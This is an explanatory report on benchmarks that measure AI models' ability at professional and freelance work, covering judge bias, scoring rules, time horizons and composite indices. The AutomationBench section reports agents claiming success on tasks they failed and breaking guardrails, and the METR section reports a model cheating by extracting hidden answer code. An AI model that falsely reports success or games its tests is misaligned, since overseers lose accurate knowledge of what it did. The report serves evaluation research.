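Some judges change their verdict when the same two submissions appear in the opposite order. In a spring 2026 test, whose results are listed in Doroshenko's newsletter, the best of 27 models reversed 19.8% of its verdicts. GDPval-AA randomises the order, so this bias doesn't systematically help any model, but it still adds noise. If position decides a fifth of the verdicts, those verdicts are in effect random, which corresponds to a q of 0.9. The current judges are newer than that test and may do better.

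Judges may also favour work by models from their own family. Suppose two submissions are equally good, but a Claude judge picks the one by Claude 60% of the time. With that judge alone, Claude would appear to be 70 points ahead. If the other two judges are neutral and each judge handles a third of the comparisons, the advantage falls to about 23 points, which is still more than the gap between first and third place. On tasks with audio or video, the panel does not reduce any bias Gemini has.

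The rankings don't suggest that judges favouring their own developers' models decides who comes first. Blockchain.News reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest rating in April, when a Gemini model was the only judge. In late November, Meta's Muse Wonder Full and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro came second and third, although neither company has a judge on the panel. OpenAI has a judge but had no model in the top 15. A smaller bias could still have shifted all these ratings.

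Artificial Analysis says it uses panels to reduce this kind of bias. For a separate test of legal work, it checked whether three judges favoured models from their own families and found "minimal bias". That result is only partly reassuring, because those judges were different models and they marked work against specific written criteria, which leaves less room for taste than choosing the better of two documents.

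A shared preference for polish would be harder to detect. If all three judges give higher scores to long, neatly formatted reports, they will agree with each other while disagreeing with experts, and adding judges won't help. Human graders may have the same weakness, since GDPval's experts possibly favoured Claude's formatting. Researchers could measure the effect by giving judges and experts some pairs of documents that differ only in layout, and other pairs with the same layout but an error in one document.

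### Why GDPval-AA left the main index

In June, GDPval-AA made up 20% of Artificial Analysis' general index, the largest weight of any test. The firm cut that to 10% in September and removed the test in version 5.0, released on 27 October. It still publishes the test's ranking separately.

The firm's version history gives no reason for the removal, but the most likely one is that GDPval-AA's tasks are public. When it launched version 4.2, Artificial Analysis (2026) said that it was adding private test sets "to prevent gaming". The share of the index based on private tasks or answers rose from 40% in that version to 45% in version 4.3 and 60% in version 5.0. In the firm's list for version 4.3, GDPval-AA has no private test set, and neither do SciCode and AA-LCR, the two other tests removed with it. Public tasks can't be the whole explanation, because Terminal-Bench 4.0 and another public test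 stayed in the index.

### AA-Briefcase: longer projects and private tasks

AA-Briefcase, which joined the index in September, now makes up the largest share of the index's knowledge-work category. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1* describes four projects, covering data science, product management, banking operations and strategy in heavy industry. Each project runs over several simulated weeks with up to five tasks a week, and the four projects have 91 tasks in total. The agent has to find what it needs among thousands of files, such as emails, Slack messages, interview transcripts, spreadsheets and board papers. Some of the files are real, and others are altered or invented. The agent has up to 500 turns and no internet access.

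The "multi-week" label needs qualification because models complete each task in a separate run and don't carry their earlier work forward. Where a later task builds on an earlier one, every model may receive the same standard version of that earlier work. This makes the comparison fairer, because one early mistake can't ruin a whole project. But the benchmark therefore doesn't test whether an agent can work with the consequences of its own earlier decisions for six weeks, as an employee would have to.

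GDPval-AA asks the judge for one overall preference, but AA-Briefcase produces three ratings:

- **Checklist success.** Judge models mark each submission against pass-or-fail criteria, including requirements hidden in the source files. A program then treats two models' results as a match and decides the winner by a fixed rule.
- **Analytical quality.** A judge compares two submissions and picks the one with the deeper and better-supported analysis.
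- **Presentation.** A judge picks the more professionally presented submission.

Rating polish separately from whether the conclusions are right shows when a model's reports look better than they are. Polish still counts towards the combined rating, but a judge's preference for it is less likely to affect the rating of the conclusions.

The checklist has its own weaknesses. The judge receives the submission but not the source files it cites, and is instructed to accept citations that are specific and well formed. An invented reference could therefore pass unless one of the criteria covers the fact it supports. The rating formula also treats checklist matches as free of judging errors because a fixed rule decides them, but that rule compares marks produced by judge models. As a safeguard, the same judge always marks a given criterion, so a strict judge is equally strict with every model.

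In early December, Claude Sonnet 5.5 led AA-Briefcase with 1811, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 1796 and Claude Fable 5.2 with 1781. The margins of error are about 10 points, much narrower than on GDPval-AA. Two models that almost tied for first place on GDPval-AA are further behind on AA-Briefcase. Kimi K3.1 Pro trails the leader by 139 points, compared with 10 on GDPval-AA, and Muse Wonder Full trails by 82, compared with 9. These larger gaps could mean that the models' makers tuned them to public tasks. But AA-Briefcase also has far more files to search and no web access, so the models may just be weaker at that kind of work.

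### From a rating to index points

Most of the tests in the general index give a percentage, so Artificial Analysis has to convert the combined AA-Briefcase rating before adding it:

index score = (Elo − 500) / 2000, limited to the range 0 to 1

The scale's anchor, GPT-5.5 at medium effort, has a rating of 1000 and therefore scores 0.25. Sonnet 5.5's rating of 1811 converts to (1811 − 500) / 2000, or about 0.66. AA-Briefcase makes up 15% of the index, so this score adds 9.8 of a possible 15 points. A lead of 100 rating points, which means winning about 64% of comparisons, adds only 0.75 index points.

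Artificial Analysis freezes a model's rating for the index when it adds the model, so later entrants don't change old scores. Any rating below 500 counts as 0 and any above 2500 as 1. The firm chose these limits and says it may move them as models improve. A score of 0.66 therefore doesn't mean that Sonnet 5.5 completed 66% of the work.

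## Paid projects, checklists and simulated offices

An Elo rating can rank models without showing whether anyone would pay for their work. The Remote Labor Index tests this more directly, with projects that freelancers had already completed, mostly for paying clients. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research organisation, built it with Scale AI.

### How finished projects became a benchmark

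For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) started with the 64 categories of work on Upwork, the freelance site that also supplied the jobs in SWE-Lancer. They ruled out 21, including work that requires a team, talking with the client or being there in person, and work that evaluators can't judge on the spot, such as improving a website's search ranking. They also left out content writing, because AI could already do much of it, and most legal work, because the files contain personal details.

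The researchers then advertised in the other 43 categories and bought samples of past work for $15 to $200 each. The 358 freelancers they hired had worked an average of 2,341 hours on Upwork and supplied 550 projects. After several rounds of review, 207 projects from freelance platforms remained, and other sources brought the total to 240, in 23 categories. The largest categories include video, computer-aided design, graphic design, game development and architecture.

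Each project has a brief, a folder of input files and the freelancer's own deliverable. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200. Some took more than 100 hours or cost over $10,000, which raises the averages to 28.9 hours and $632.60. The researchers keep 230 of the projects private.

### Would a reasonable client accept it?

Three evaluators judge each AI deliverable, and the majority decides. Each evaluator reads the brief, then examines the freelancer's deliverable and then the AI's. Unlike GDPval's graders, they know which is which. They can judge that the AI's work is worse than the freelancer's and a reasonable client would reject it, that it meets the brief as well as the freelancer's and a client would accept it, or that it is better. If the freelancer's version has small flaws, evaluators must overlook similar flaws in the AI's.

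automation rate = projects where the AI's work is at least as good as the freelancer's / all projects

The team had first tried a detailed rubric for each project, but found that a design could satisfy the rubric and still fall short of professional standards.

Evaluators agreed with each other 94.4% of the time, but this is weak evidence that their grades were reliable. Nearly all the early AI work failed, and two people who each approved a random 3% of it would also agree about 94% of the time. The researchers' own rechecks are better evidence. They audited every deliverable that the evaluators had approved, and when they regraded work from 50 random projects, they found none that had been wrongly rejected.

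These checks were done when most failures were obvious. An evaluation took 11.4 minutes on average, and evaluators could stop as soon as they found a flaw that made the work unusable. A wrong measurement in convincing building plans is much harder to spot than an empty file. Mazeika and colleagues expected agreement between evaluators to fall, and evaluations to take longer, as AI work improved.

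### From 2.5% to 41.3% in 13 months

| Date | Leading agent | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 (high effort) | 41.3% |

The 2.5% for Manus, a commercial agent, amounts to six projects. The mid-2026 figure comes from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, which also gives 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. The center ran these newer models in stronger harnesses, so the rise may not be due entirely to the models. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives Fable 5 16.1%, which differs from the mid-2026 figure by less than one project.

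The November figure comes from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, which also lists Claude Opus 5.5 at 21.3%, GPT-6 Astra at 20.8% and Claude Fable 5.1 at 17.9%. With 240 projects, the standard error of a score near 41% is about three points, so chance can't explain a 20-point lead.

The Decoder reports that human evaluators at the Center for AI Safety graded the mid-2026 results. The Center and Scale AI maintain the public rankings, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. Anthropic does not state in its results table who ran the agents or graded their work in November, and refers readers to the model's system card for its methods.

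All four scores match whole numbers of projects out of 240 (99, 51, 50 and 43), and two of them are impossible with only the 230 private projects. The tests therefore probably used the full set, which means that the Index's owners either ran them or shared the private projects. If Anthropic graded its own model's work, the 41.3% deserves more caution than the earlier results.

Part of the improvement may be specific to the kinds of work in the Index. Anthropic calls Fable 5.2 its best model for designing objects and reports that it can produce animations and videos with sound. In the same table, Fable 5.2 scores slightly below Opus 5.5 on AA-Briefcase, which consists of office work.

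A rate of 41.3% also doesn't mean that AI could take over 41.3% of freelance work. The Index leaves out many kinds of work, and it counts a $50 job the same as a $5,000 one. In the first results, Manus completed 2.5% of the projects but earned 1.2% of the money.

### Why the first GDPval and Index results were so far apart

GPT-5 won or tied 38.8% of its comparisons in the first GDPval results, but had an automation rate of 1.7% on the Index a month later. Both tests compare the model with a professional and count a tie as a success, so most of the gap must come from differences in the tasks.

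The Index's projects are longer, with a median of 11.5 hours compared with four for GDPval. Their deliverables include videos, 3D models and playable games, which an agent has to watch, rotate or play to find out whether they work, whereas GDPval consists largely of documents, spreadsheets and slides, which models can produce by writing text or code. In the first results, about 18% of the AI deliverables had corrupted or unusable files and 36% were incomplete. One agent delivered an eight-second video instead of an eight-minute one, and another drew a house whose appearance changed from one view to the next. The researchers also excluded content writing, which was among the work that models did best.

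Neither benchmark's standard for acceptable work is always stricter. A GDPval grader chooses the better of two deliverables, so flawed work can win if the expert's is worse, while an Index evaluator rejects anything a client couldn't use. But an Index evaluator might accept work that is slightly less polished than the freelancer's, which a GDPval grader would count as a loss. The difference in standards therefore probably explains less of the gap than the length of the projects and the types of file.

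### Breaking work into a checklist

Checklist tests avoid the cost of human graders much as FrontierCode does, with criteria that experts write once and a judge model then applies.

*APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from the recruitment and data company Mercor, has 480 tasks in investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. Teams of professionals first acted out 33 projects, such as planning a wellness company's expansion abroad. Over five to ten days, they took roles such as partner and analyst, wrote to each other and produced the work. Each project produced an average of 166 files, and experts then wrote tasks that an agent can solve only by using those files.

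In one task, the agent has to calculate a company's price-earnings ratio to two decimal places, using the share price from a valuation model and the earnings per share from the annual accounts. Most tasks (422), including this one, need only a written reply. The others require the agent to create or edit a document, spreadsheet or presentation.

Each task has one to ten criteria, about four on average, all of which experts considered essential. The judge model receives one criterion at a time, along with the request, the agent's output and a log of the agent's changes. The judge agreed with experts on 98.5% of 747 verdicts, compared with 72% for always answering "not met". Judge models are much more reliable at checking single criteria like these than at comparing whole deliverables.

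Experts who had not worked on the tasks also completed 96 of them from scratch, taking an average of 1.37 hours per task. They found minor problems in a tenth of the tasks. The paper reports their times but no human score.

*GDP.pdf* (Garre, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026) tests the narrower skill of answering a question about a long document. The researchers, who work at the data company Surge AI, collected questions that professionals in ten fields had faced in their own jobs. They kept 100 that at least two leading models had got seriously wrong.

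One question requires listing the first five companies to offer paid bereavement leave, in order. The answer is in a table spanning several pages, but a footnote changes Mastercard's date and removes it from the first five. Most models ignored the footnote. Another question concerns a road accident involving a motorhome that somebody lives in. Models correctly read the part of the insurance policy that grants cover but never reached the exclusions that remove it. A reader who does not know the policy would find such an answer convincing because the clause it cites exists.

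The judge model doesn't see the PDF, so, as on AA-Briefcase, a false claim can pass if no criterion covers it.

### Average score and all-pass rate

A checklist can produce two very different scores:

mean score = average over tasks of (criteria met / criteria in the task)

all-pass rate = tasks with every criterion met / all tasks

GDP.pdf has about 13 criteria per question. Suppose a model meets each criterion 95% of the time, independently of the others. Its mean score is 95%, but its chance of meeting all 13, the all-pass rate, is 0.95^13, or about 51%. If it met each criterion 99% of the time, the all-pass rate would be 88%, and at 90% it would be 25%.

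Real mistakes tend to cluster, because reading the wrong column of a table can make an answer fail several criteria at once. If 5% of the model's answers failed every criterion and the rest were perfect, the mean score and the all-pass rate would both be 95%. If the same number of failures were spread out so that no answer missed more than one criterion, the mean score would still be 95%, but the all-pass rate would be only 35%.

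The first APEX-Agents results show this clustering. The leader, Gemini 3 Flash, had a mean score of 39.5% and an all-pass rate of 24.0%. If it had a 39.5% chance of meeting each criterion, independently of the others, its all-pass rate would have been about 11%, even allowing for the tasks with one or two criteria. It met none of the criteria in about 40% of its attempts.

The all-pass rate is the better guide when nobody will check the work, since one missed exclusion can reverse an insurance decision. If an expert will correct the result, the mean score better indicates how much is left to do. But the mean score gives trivial and crucial criteria in the same task equal weight. An empty answer can also earn points, because it satisfies any criterion that only forbids a mistake. *GDP.xlsx* (2026), a similar test for spreadsheets, therefore gives every task at least one criterion that an empty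 answer fails, and ranks models by all-pass rate.

The all-pass rate depends on how finely the experts divide the work into criteria. Splitting one criterion into two can only lower the rate or leave it unchanged, so the rates on two benchmarks with different rubrics aren't comparable.

Testers can choose different measures for the same tasks. The APEX-Agents paper ranked agents by all-pass rate, but Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Agents* now ranks them by mean score and also reports the all-pass rate. Testers can use different settings too. *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026) ran the benchmark with its own harness and says its scores aren't directly comparable with the public ranking, where models use maximum reasoning effort and newer tools.

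Artificial Analysis' *APEX-Agents-AA Benchmark* uses 452 of the tasks and the all-pass rule. Qwen4 Max leads with 59.1%, followed by Gemini 3.5 Flash with 47.1%. Gemini 3.5 Flash is well behind Google's current models, so the ranking may not yet include many of the newest ones.

Artificial Analysis' *GDP.pdf Benchmark* ranks Gemini 4 Neon first, with an all-pass rate of 33.4%. Surge AI's own ranking had GPT-5.6 Sol first in July with 30.7%, but Surge AI uses a different judge model and gives models the original PDF, while Artificial Analysis gives them extracted text and, where possible, page images. Garre and colleagues chose questions that leading models had already failed, so neither score shows how often models fail ordinary questions about documents.

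### Checking what an agent did to an office

*AutomationBench* (Shepard and Salimans, 2026) tests whether an agent can operate business software without breaking a company's rules. It simulates 47 applications, such as Gmail, Slack and Zoom. The agent works through their APIs, which programs use to read and change each other's data, and has to find the right commands itself. Language models wrote the tasks, based on workflows that Zapier's customers had wanted to automate.

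In one task, a Zoom meeting clashes with a Google Calendar event. The agent has to find the company's priority policy in a spreadsheet and work out which meeting takes precedence. It then adds "[RESCHEDULED]" to the other meeting's title and posts a summary on Slack with both meetings' ID numbers. When the agent stops, a program checks the data in the simulated apps, regardless of the steps the agent took.

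These checks catch mistakes that would not show up in a well-written report. Claude Opus 4.7 declared success on 72% of the tasks it failed, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so on 91%. A common mistake was to update only some entries in a list and then report the whole list as done. The checks can also detect damage, such as when an agent sends the right email to the right customer but also sends it to everyone else. Someone who saw only the email would not notice the error.

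Zapier gives no partial credit. Artificial Analysis uses a different rule in its own version, AutomationBench-AA. It separates objectives, which the agent has to achieve, from guardrails, which are conditions that hold at the start and must still hold at the end:

score = 0, if the agent breaks any guardrail

score = objectives met / all objectives, otherwise

An agent that meets eight of ten objectives and breaks nothing scores 0.8, but one that meets all ten and emails a customer it should not have contacted scores 0.

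Scores depend heavily on the scoring rule. On Artificial Analysis' AutomationBench-AA, Gemini 4 Carbon completes 94% of objectives when the scoring ignores guardrails, but scores 77.8% when it includes them. Anthropic's table lists the same model at 53.9% on AutomationBench, apparently under Zapier's all-or-nothing rule. Gemini 4 Neon leads AutomationBench-AA with 79.3%. In April, Claude Opus 4.7 became the first model to lead Zapier's ranking, with 9.9% under the all-or-nothing rule.

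Counting only broken guardrails would favour agents that do very little. Some small, old models have almost no violations, probably because they barely change anything. Among the models in Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AutomationBench-AA* (2026), violations ranged from 0.46 to 1.26 per task. Those models completed about a third of the objectives in finance and roughly 60% in customer support and operations.

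Programs can check only what somebody thought to specify. The private set that Artificial Analysis uses has nearly 12,000 checks for 657 tasks, about 18 each, and an agent can still do harm that none of them covers. The checks also compare exact text, so they can confirm that a Slack message contains the right number, but not that a colleague would understand it or that an email to an angry customer is tactful. If a task calls for a judgment about, for example, how urgent a complaint is, the agent has to record its decision in a field that a program can read.

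Shepard and Salimans report no human score either. To check that the tasks were solvable, they gave models hints about which commands to use, and even small models then solved about 80% to 100% of the tasks. This shows the tasks are possible, but not how often an office worker would complete them without breaking a rule.

The table lists the latest leading scores. They can't be ranked against one another because each test has its own tasks and definition of success.

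| Benchmark | Task source | Human baseline | Grader | Scoring rule | Leading score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | Finished freelance projects | The freelancer's deliverable, time and price | Three people per deliverable | Share of projects at least as good as the freelancer's | 41.3% (Claude Fable 5.2) |
| APEX-Agents-AA | Experts' tasks in simulated projects | Times for 96 tasks, no score | Judge model with a rubric | All-pass rate | 59.1% (Qwen4 Max) |
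| GDP.pdf (Artificial Analysis) | Professionals' questions about real PDFs | Expert reference answers, no score | Judge model with a rubric | All-pass rate | 33.4% (Gemini 4 Neon) |
| AutomationBench-AA | Model-written tasks based on customers' workflows | None | Programs that check the final state | Share of objectives met, or zero if a guardrail breaks | 79.3% (Gemini 4 Neon) |

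## Putting models on one scale: task length and combined indices

A score on the Remote Labor Index can't be compared with one on Terminal-Bench, and most benchmarks eventually saturate, so researchers have tried to put models on a single scale that outlasts any one test. METR measures ability by the length of task a model can complete. Epoch AI estimates ability from results on many benchmarks, and Artificial Analysis takes a weighted average of results on nine.

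### Measuring ability in human working time

METR's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a given probability. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks and times them. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. If METR has no reliable human time, it estimates the length. The model attempts each task six to eight times, and each attempt passes or fails.

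METR then fits a curve to the results, using a formula that METR (2026) sets out in a review of its own assumptions:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here t is the task's length, and h and β are estimated separately for each model. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. β describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon for any other probability p is

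horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

which makes the 80% horizon h × (1/4)^(1/β). Because the formula uses logarithms, going from 10 to 20 minutes counts as the same step as going from 10 to 20 hours.

Suppose a model makes 50 attempts at tasks of each of four lengths. These numbers are invented.

| Human time | 15 minutes | 1 hour | 4 hours | 16 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes out of 50 | 47 | 40 | 25 | 10 |
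| Success rate | 94% | 80% | 50% | 20% |

A curve with h = 4 hours and β = 1 fits these results almost exactly, giving the model a 50% horizon of four hours and an 80% horizon of one hour. A second model with the same h but a β of 2 would have an 80% horizon of two hours, because its success rate falls more sharply around four hours.

Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people, so a four-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model works for four hours. Success also varies among tasks of similar length, so the model doesn't have an even chance on every four-hour task. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always passed about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

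### From 110 minutes to at least 16 hours

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reported the first results, using 170 tasks. OpenAI's o3 had a 50% horizon of about 110 minutes, and the best models' horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

METR (2026) released a larger suite, Time Horizon 1.1, in January. It has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and the number that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. With the new suite, METR estimated a doubling time of about 4.3 months for models released since 2023. Over a year, that rate multiplies the horizon by 6.9, compared with 3.3 for a seven-month doubling time.

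Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes. In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of "at least 16 hours" and a 95% confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

### Where the suite runs out

Only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, and none takes more than 30 hours. If a model passes most of the longest tasks, its results would look much the same whether its horizon was 20 hours or 200. METR called the suite "nearly saturated" in its February progress report (METR (2026)) and now warns that any measurement above 16 hours is unreliable.

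Newer models have made time horizons even harder to measure. In June METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on the model's ability. GPT-5.6 Sol's result depended heavily on how METR treated cheating, because counting runs with cheating as passes gives a longer horizon than counting them as failures. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested in the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

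By the autumn, METR was relying on other evidence. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 to be "a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks", based mainly on information from Anthropic and the model's performance on one task, speeding up the training of a small language model. This judgment is reasonable, but it doesn't place the model on a scale.

On 20 November, METR published a new version of its measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new version adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite. The longer tasks extend the range that the suite can measure, but they rely more on estimates of how long people would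 take, since few people can be hired to spend weeks on a test.

### A few tasks can move a horizon by hours

*How to game the METR plot* points out that METR's data had only 14 tasks of one to four hours, the range that mattered most for the leading models of 2025. The topics of those tasks were public, so a laboratory could have raised its model's horizon by training it on those few topics, perhaps unintentionally.

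METR has since enlarged the suite and recalculated the horizons using only private tasks. Most 50% horizons changed by 5–10%, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because the recalculation excluded a few public machine-learning tasks on which it had done very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign of memorisation. The recalculation doesn't fully resolve the objection, because a laboratory can train on a known topic without seeing the task. METR agrees that the choice of tasks is the largest source of uncertainty, and its confidence intervals, which often run from half the estimate to double it, are meant to reflect this.

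### Human times from people new to the code

The professionals METR times have about five years' experience on average, but they have never seen the project. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* reports one comparison in which outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the project's own maintainers. If that ratio applied generally, a 12-hour horizon would correspond to between 40 minutes and 2.4 hours of a maintainer's time. METR acknowledges this difference and says a two-hour task should be read as one that a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours.

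The times are also noisy. METR estimates that 80% of individual timings fall within about a factor of three of the task's true length. Some of the longest times probably come from people who happened to work slowly, which exaggerates the horizons of the strongest models. Correcting for this might reduce Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by 25–40%, though METR is very unsure of the figure.

Another correction has the opposite effect. METR averages only the successful human attempts, and ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that accounting for the failed ones raises horizons by 28–47%. The doubling time, however, moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that makes every task look twice as long doubles every model's horizon but does not change the growth rate, so the trend is more trustworthy than any single horizon. However, METR may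 have given its harder tasks to its stronger professionals. This would make the long tasks look too short compared with the easy ones and could change the doubling time, but ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check.

### Tidy tasks with automatic grading

METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and a result that a program can check, which METR says makes them much "cleaner" than most paid work. The agents it tested did worse on messier tasks, and worse still when people judged the whole result, as in its study with maintainers. In the 2025 paper, though, horizons grew at similar rates on the messier and the tidier tasks. The tidiness of the tasks therefore casts more doubt on reading a horizon as the length of job a model can take over than on the claim that horizons are growing fast.

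In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) also thinks the growth is overstated. He compares estimated 80% horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own internal work. For the same models, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. That gap is too large to dismiss, but tidy tasks can't explain all of it. METR never measured the longer horizons, which are extrapolated from the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the companies' tasks differ from METR's in many other ways.

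The November update is METR's most direct response. It includes tasks that call for judgment, and models did much worse on these than on coding. In one, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, quoted in Newsroom America, welcomed the move towards more creative tests but said much more work was needed.

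### Why doing better on easy tasks can shorten a horizon

The fitted curve can also lower a model's time horizon when its results improve. When METR changed Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task under 15 minutes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine.

A steep curve predicts that a strong model will almost never fail a very short task. Models occasionally do, and each of these failures counts heavily against a steep curve, so the program fits a flatter one. The flatter curve drops below 80% at a shorter task length and reaches 50% at a longer one, which shortens the 80% horizon and lengthens the 50% horizon. With the failures on very short tasks removed, Opus 4.6's 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours.

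METR tried about ten other ways of fitting the data. For recent models, reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. METR points out that most of these results stay within its published intervals, but that is mostly because the intervals are so wide.

The logarithmic scale also assumes that multiplying the human time by a given factor always adds the same amount of difficulty for a model. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on the 228 tasks with results from 26 models. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for the models. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. A model whose horizon rises quickly between 2 and 30 minutes has improved less than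 the chart suggests.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's index, the ECI, needs no human times. It uses item response theory, a method that exam boards use to compare pupils who sat different papers. Each model has an ability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a steepness α. The expected score of model m on benchmark b is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α_b(C_m − D_b)))

The difficulty is the ability at which a model would score 50%. The steepness is how quickly scores rise as ability increases. A program estimates all these numbers together by choosing the values that best fit the known scores.

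Suppose an easy benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and a hard one has a difficulty of 165, both with a steepness of 0.2. Model A takes only the easy one and scores 88%, while Model B takes only the hard one and scores 27%. The formula gives both models an ability of 160. This comparison works only because other models have taken both benchmarks, or because other benchmarks link the two. Without that overlap, nobody could tell how much harder the second benchmark was.

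The notes *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* list this tolerance for missing results as one of the method's main advantages. According to the notes, Anthropic used the method, with its own internal benchmarks added, to track progress up to Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's and Epoch AI's figures for the same model can differ because they come from different sets of tests.

### What an ECI point means

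Epoch AI fixed the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150. As with Elo ratings, only the gaps between scores are meaningful, so a model that scores 166 is not 28% better than one that scores 130. On a benchmark with a steepness of 0.2, a model five points above the benchmark's difficulty would score 73%, and one five points below would score 27%.

Equal gaps on the scale represent equal differences in ability only if the formula is right. If scores followed a different S-shaped curve, some gaps would widen and others would shrink, though the models would mostly stay in the same order. Users may also benefit more from a five-point gain in some parts of the scale than in others. The last few points before a model can finish a job unaided may matter far more than the 20 before them.

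Near the top of a benchmark, a small change in score corresponds to a large change in estimated ability. If a benchmark's steepness is 0.2, a rise from 96% to 98% corresponds to 3.6 points of ability, compared with 0.4 points for a rise from 50% to 52%. A few faulty tests on a nearly saturated benchmark could therefore distort a model's estimated ability, unless results from harder benchmarks outweigh that benchmark's score.

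Epoch AI found that the best ECI score rose by 14 points a year after the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. When Epoch developed the index, five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon. At that rate, 14 points a year means the time horizon doubles every 4.3 months, which matches METR's estimate. The estimates agree partly because the five-point rule came from comparing the two scales, but the match still suggests that METR's fast trend isn't specific to its tasks.

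### Who leads overall and who leads in software

Epoch AI also publishes single-subject versions of the index. These use each benchmark's difficulty from the general index but score models only on benchmarks in that subject. The table shows scores from Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*.

| Model | Overall | Software engineering | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
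| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 164 | 170 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 | 167 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 162 | – | – |

GPT-6 Astra led overall but trailed Fable 5.1 in software. Like an Elo rating, the index assumes that one number can describe a model. If the gaps are real, that assumption fails here, and the overall ranking would have misled anyone choosing a coding model. But both gaps are small. Among earlier models, o3's score of 147 had a 90% interval of about 145 to 149, so a lead of two or three points may be noise.

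*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had the two highest overall scores by late November.

### A fixed average: the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index

Artificial Analysis uses a simpler method. Version 5.0.1 of its index is a weighted average of nine tests in four categories, each worth 25%.

| Category | Tests and weights |
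|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase v1.1 (15%), AutomationBench-AA (5%), GDP.pdf (5%) |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 (15%), Terminal-Bench 4.0 (10%) |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 (15%), CritPt v2, a set of hard physics problems (10%) |
| General | AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge (15%), HLE-Diamond, a set of difficult questions (10%) |

The firm chooses the weights, whereas the ECI estimates from the data how informative each benchmark is. Anyone can check the average with a calculator, but it requires a model to have a result on every test and doesn't account for how hard each test is.

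The categories also overlap. Terminal-Bench-Science, like Terminal-Bench, has agents work at a command line, so a model that is good at this gains in two categories. In AA-Omniscience, accuracy counts for 10% of the index and avoiding wrong guesses for 5%. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra had a 59% rate of guessing wrongly instead of admitting that it didn't know. That earned it about two of the five points, and it could gain up to three more by admitting ignorance, without knowing anything new.

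Those points matter because the leading models have close scores. In mid-November Claude Fable 5.2 was first, followed by GPT-6.2 Astra with 62, Gemini 4 Carbon with 60 and Claude Opus 5.5 with 59. GPT-6.2 Astra scored five points higher than GPT-6 Astra, but the two tied on the firm's Coding Agent Index.

### How new contents change the order

In a fixed average, replacing a test with a harder one lowers scores even though the models haven't changed. Claude Fable 5 scored 39.3 points lower on Terminal-Bench 4.0 than on version 2.1. At a 10% weight, that switch alone would lower its index score by 3.9 points. The ECI would treat the newer version as a separate benchmark with a higher difficulty, so the model's estimated ability wouldn't necessarily fall.

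A replacement can also change which model is ahead, as when Artificial Analysis swapped SWE-bench Pro for DeepSWE and Codex overtook Claude Code.

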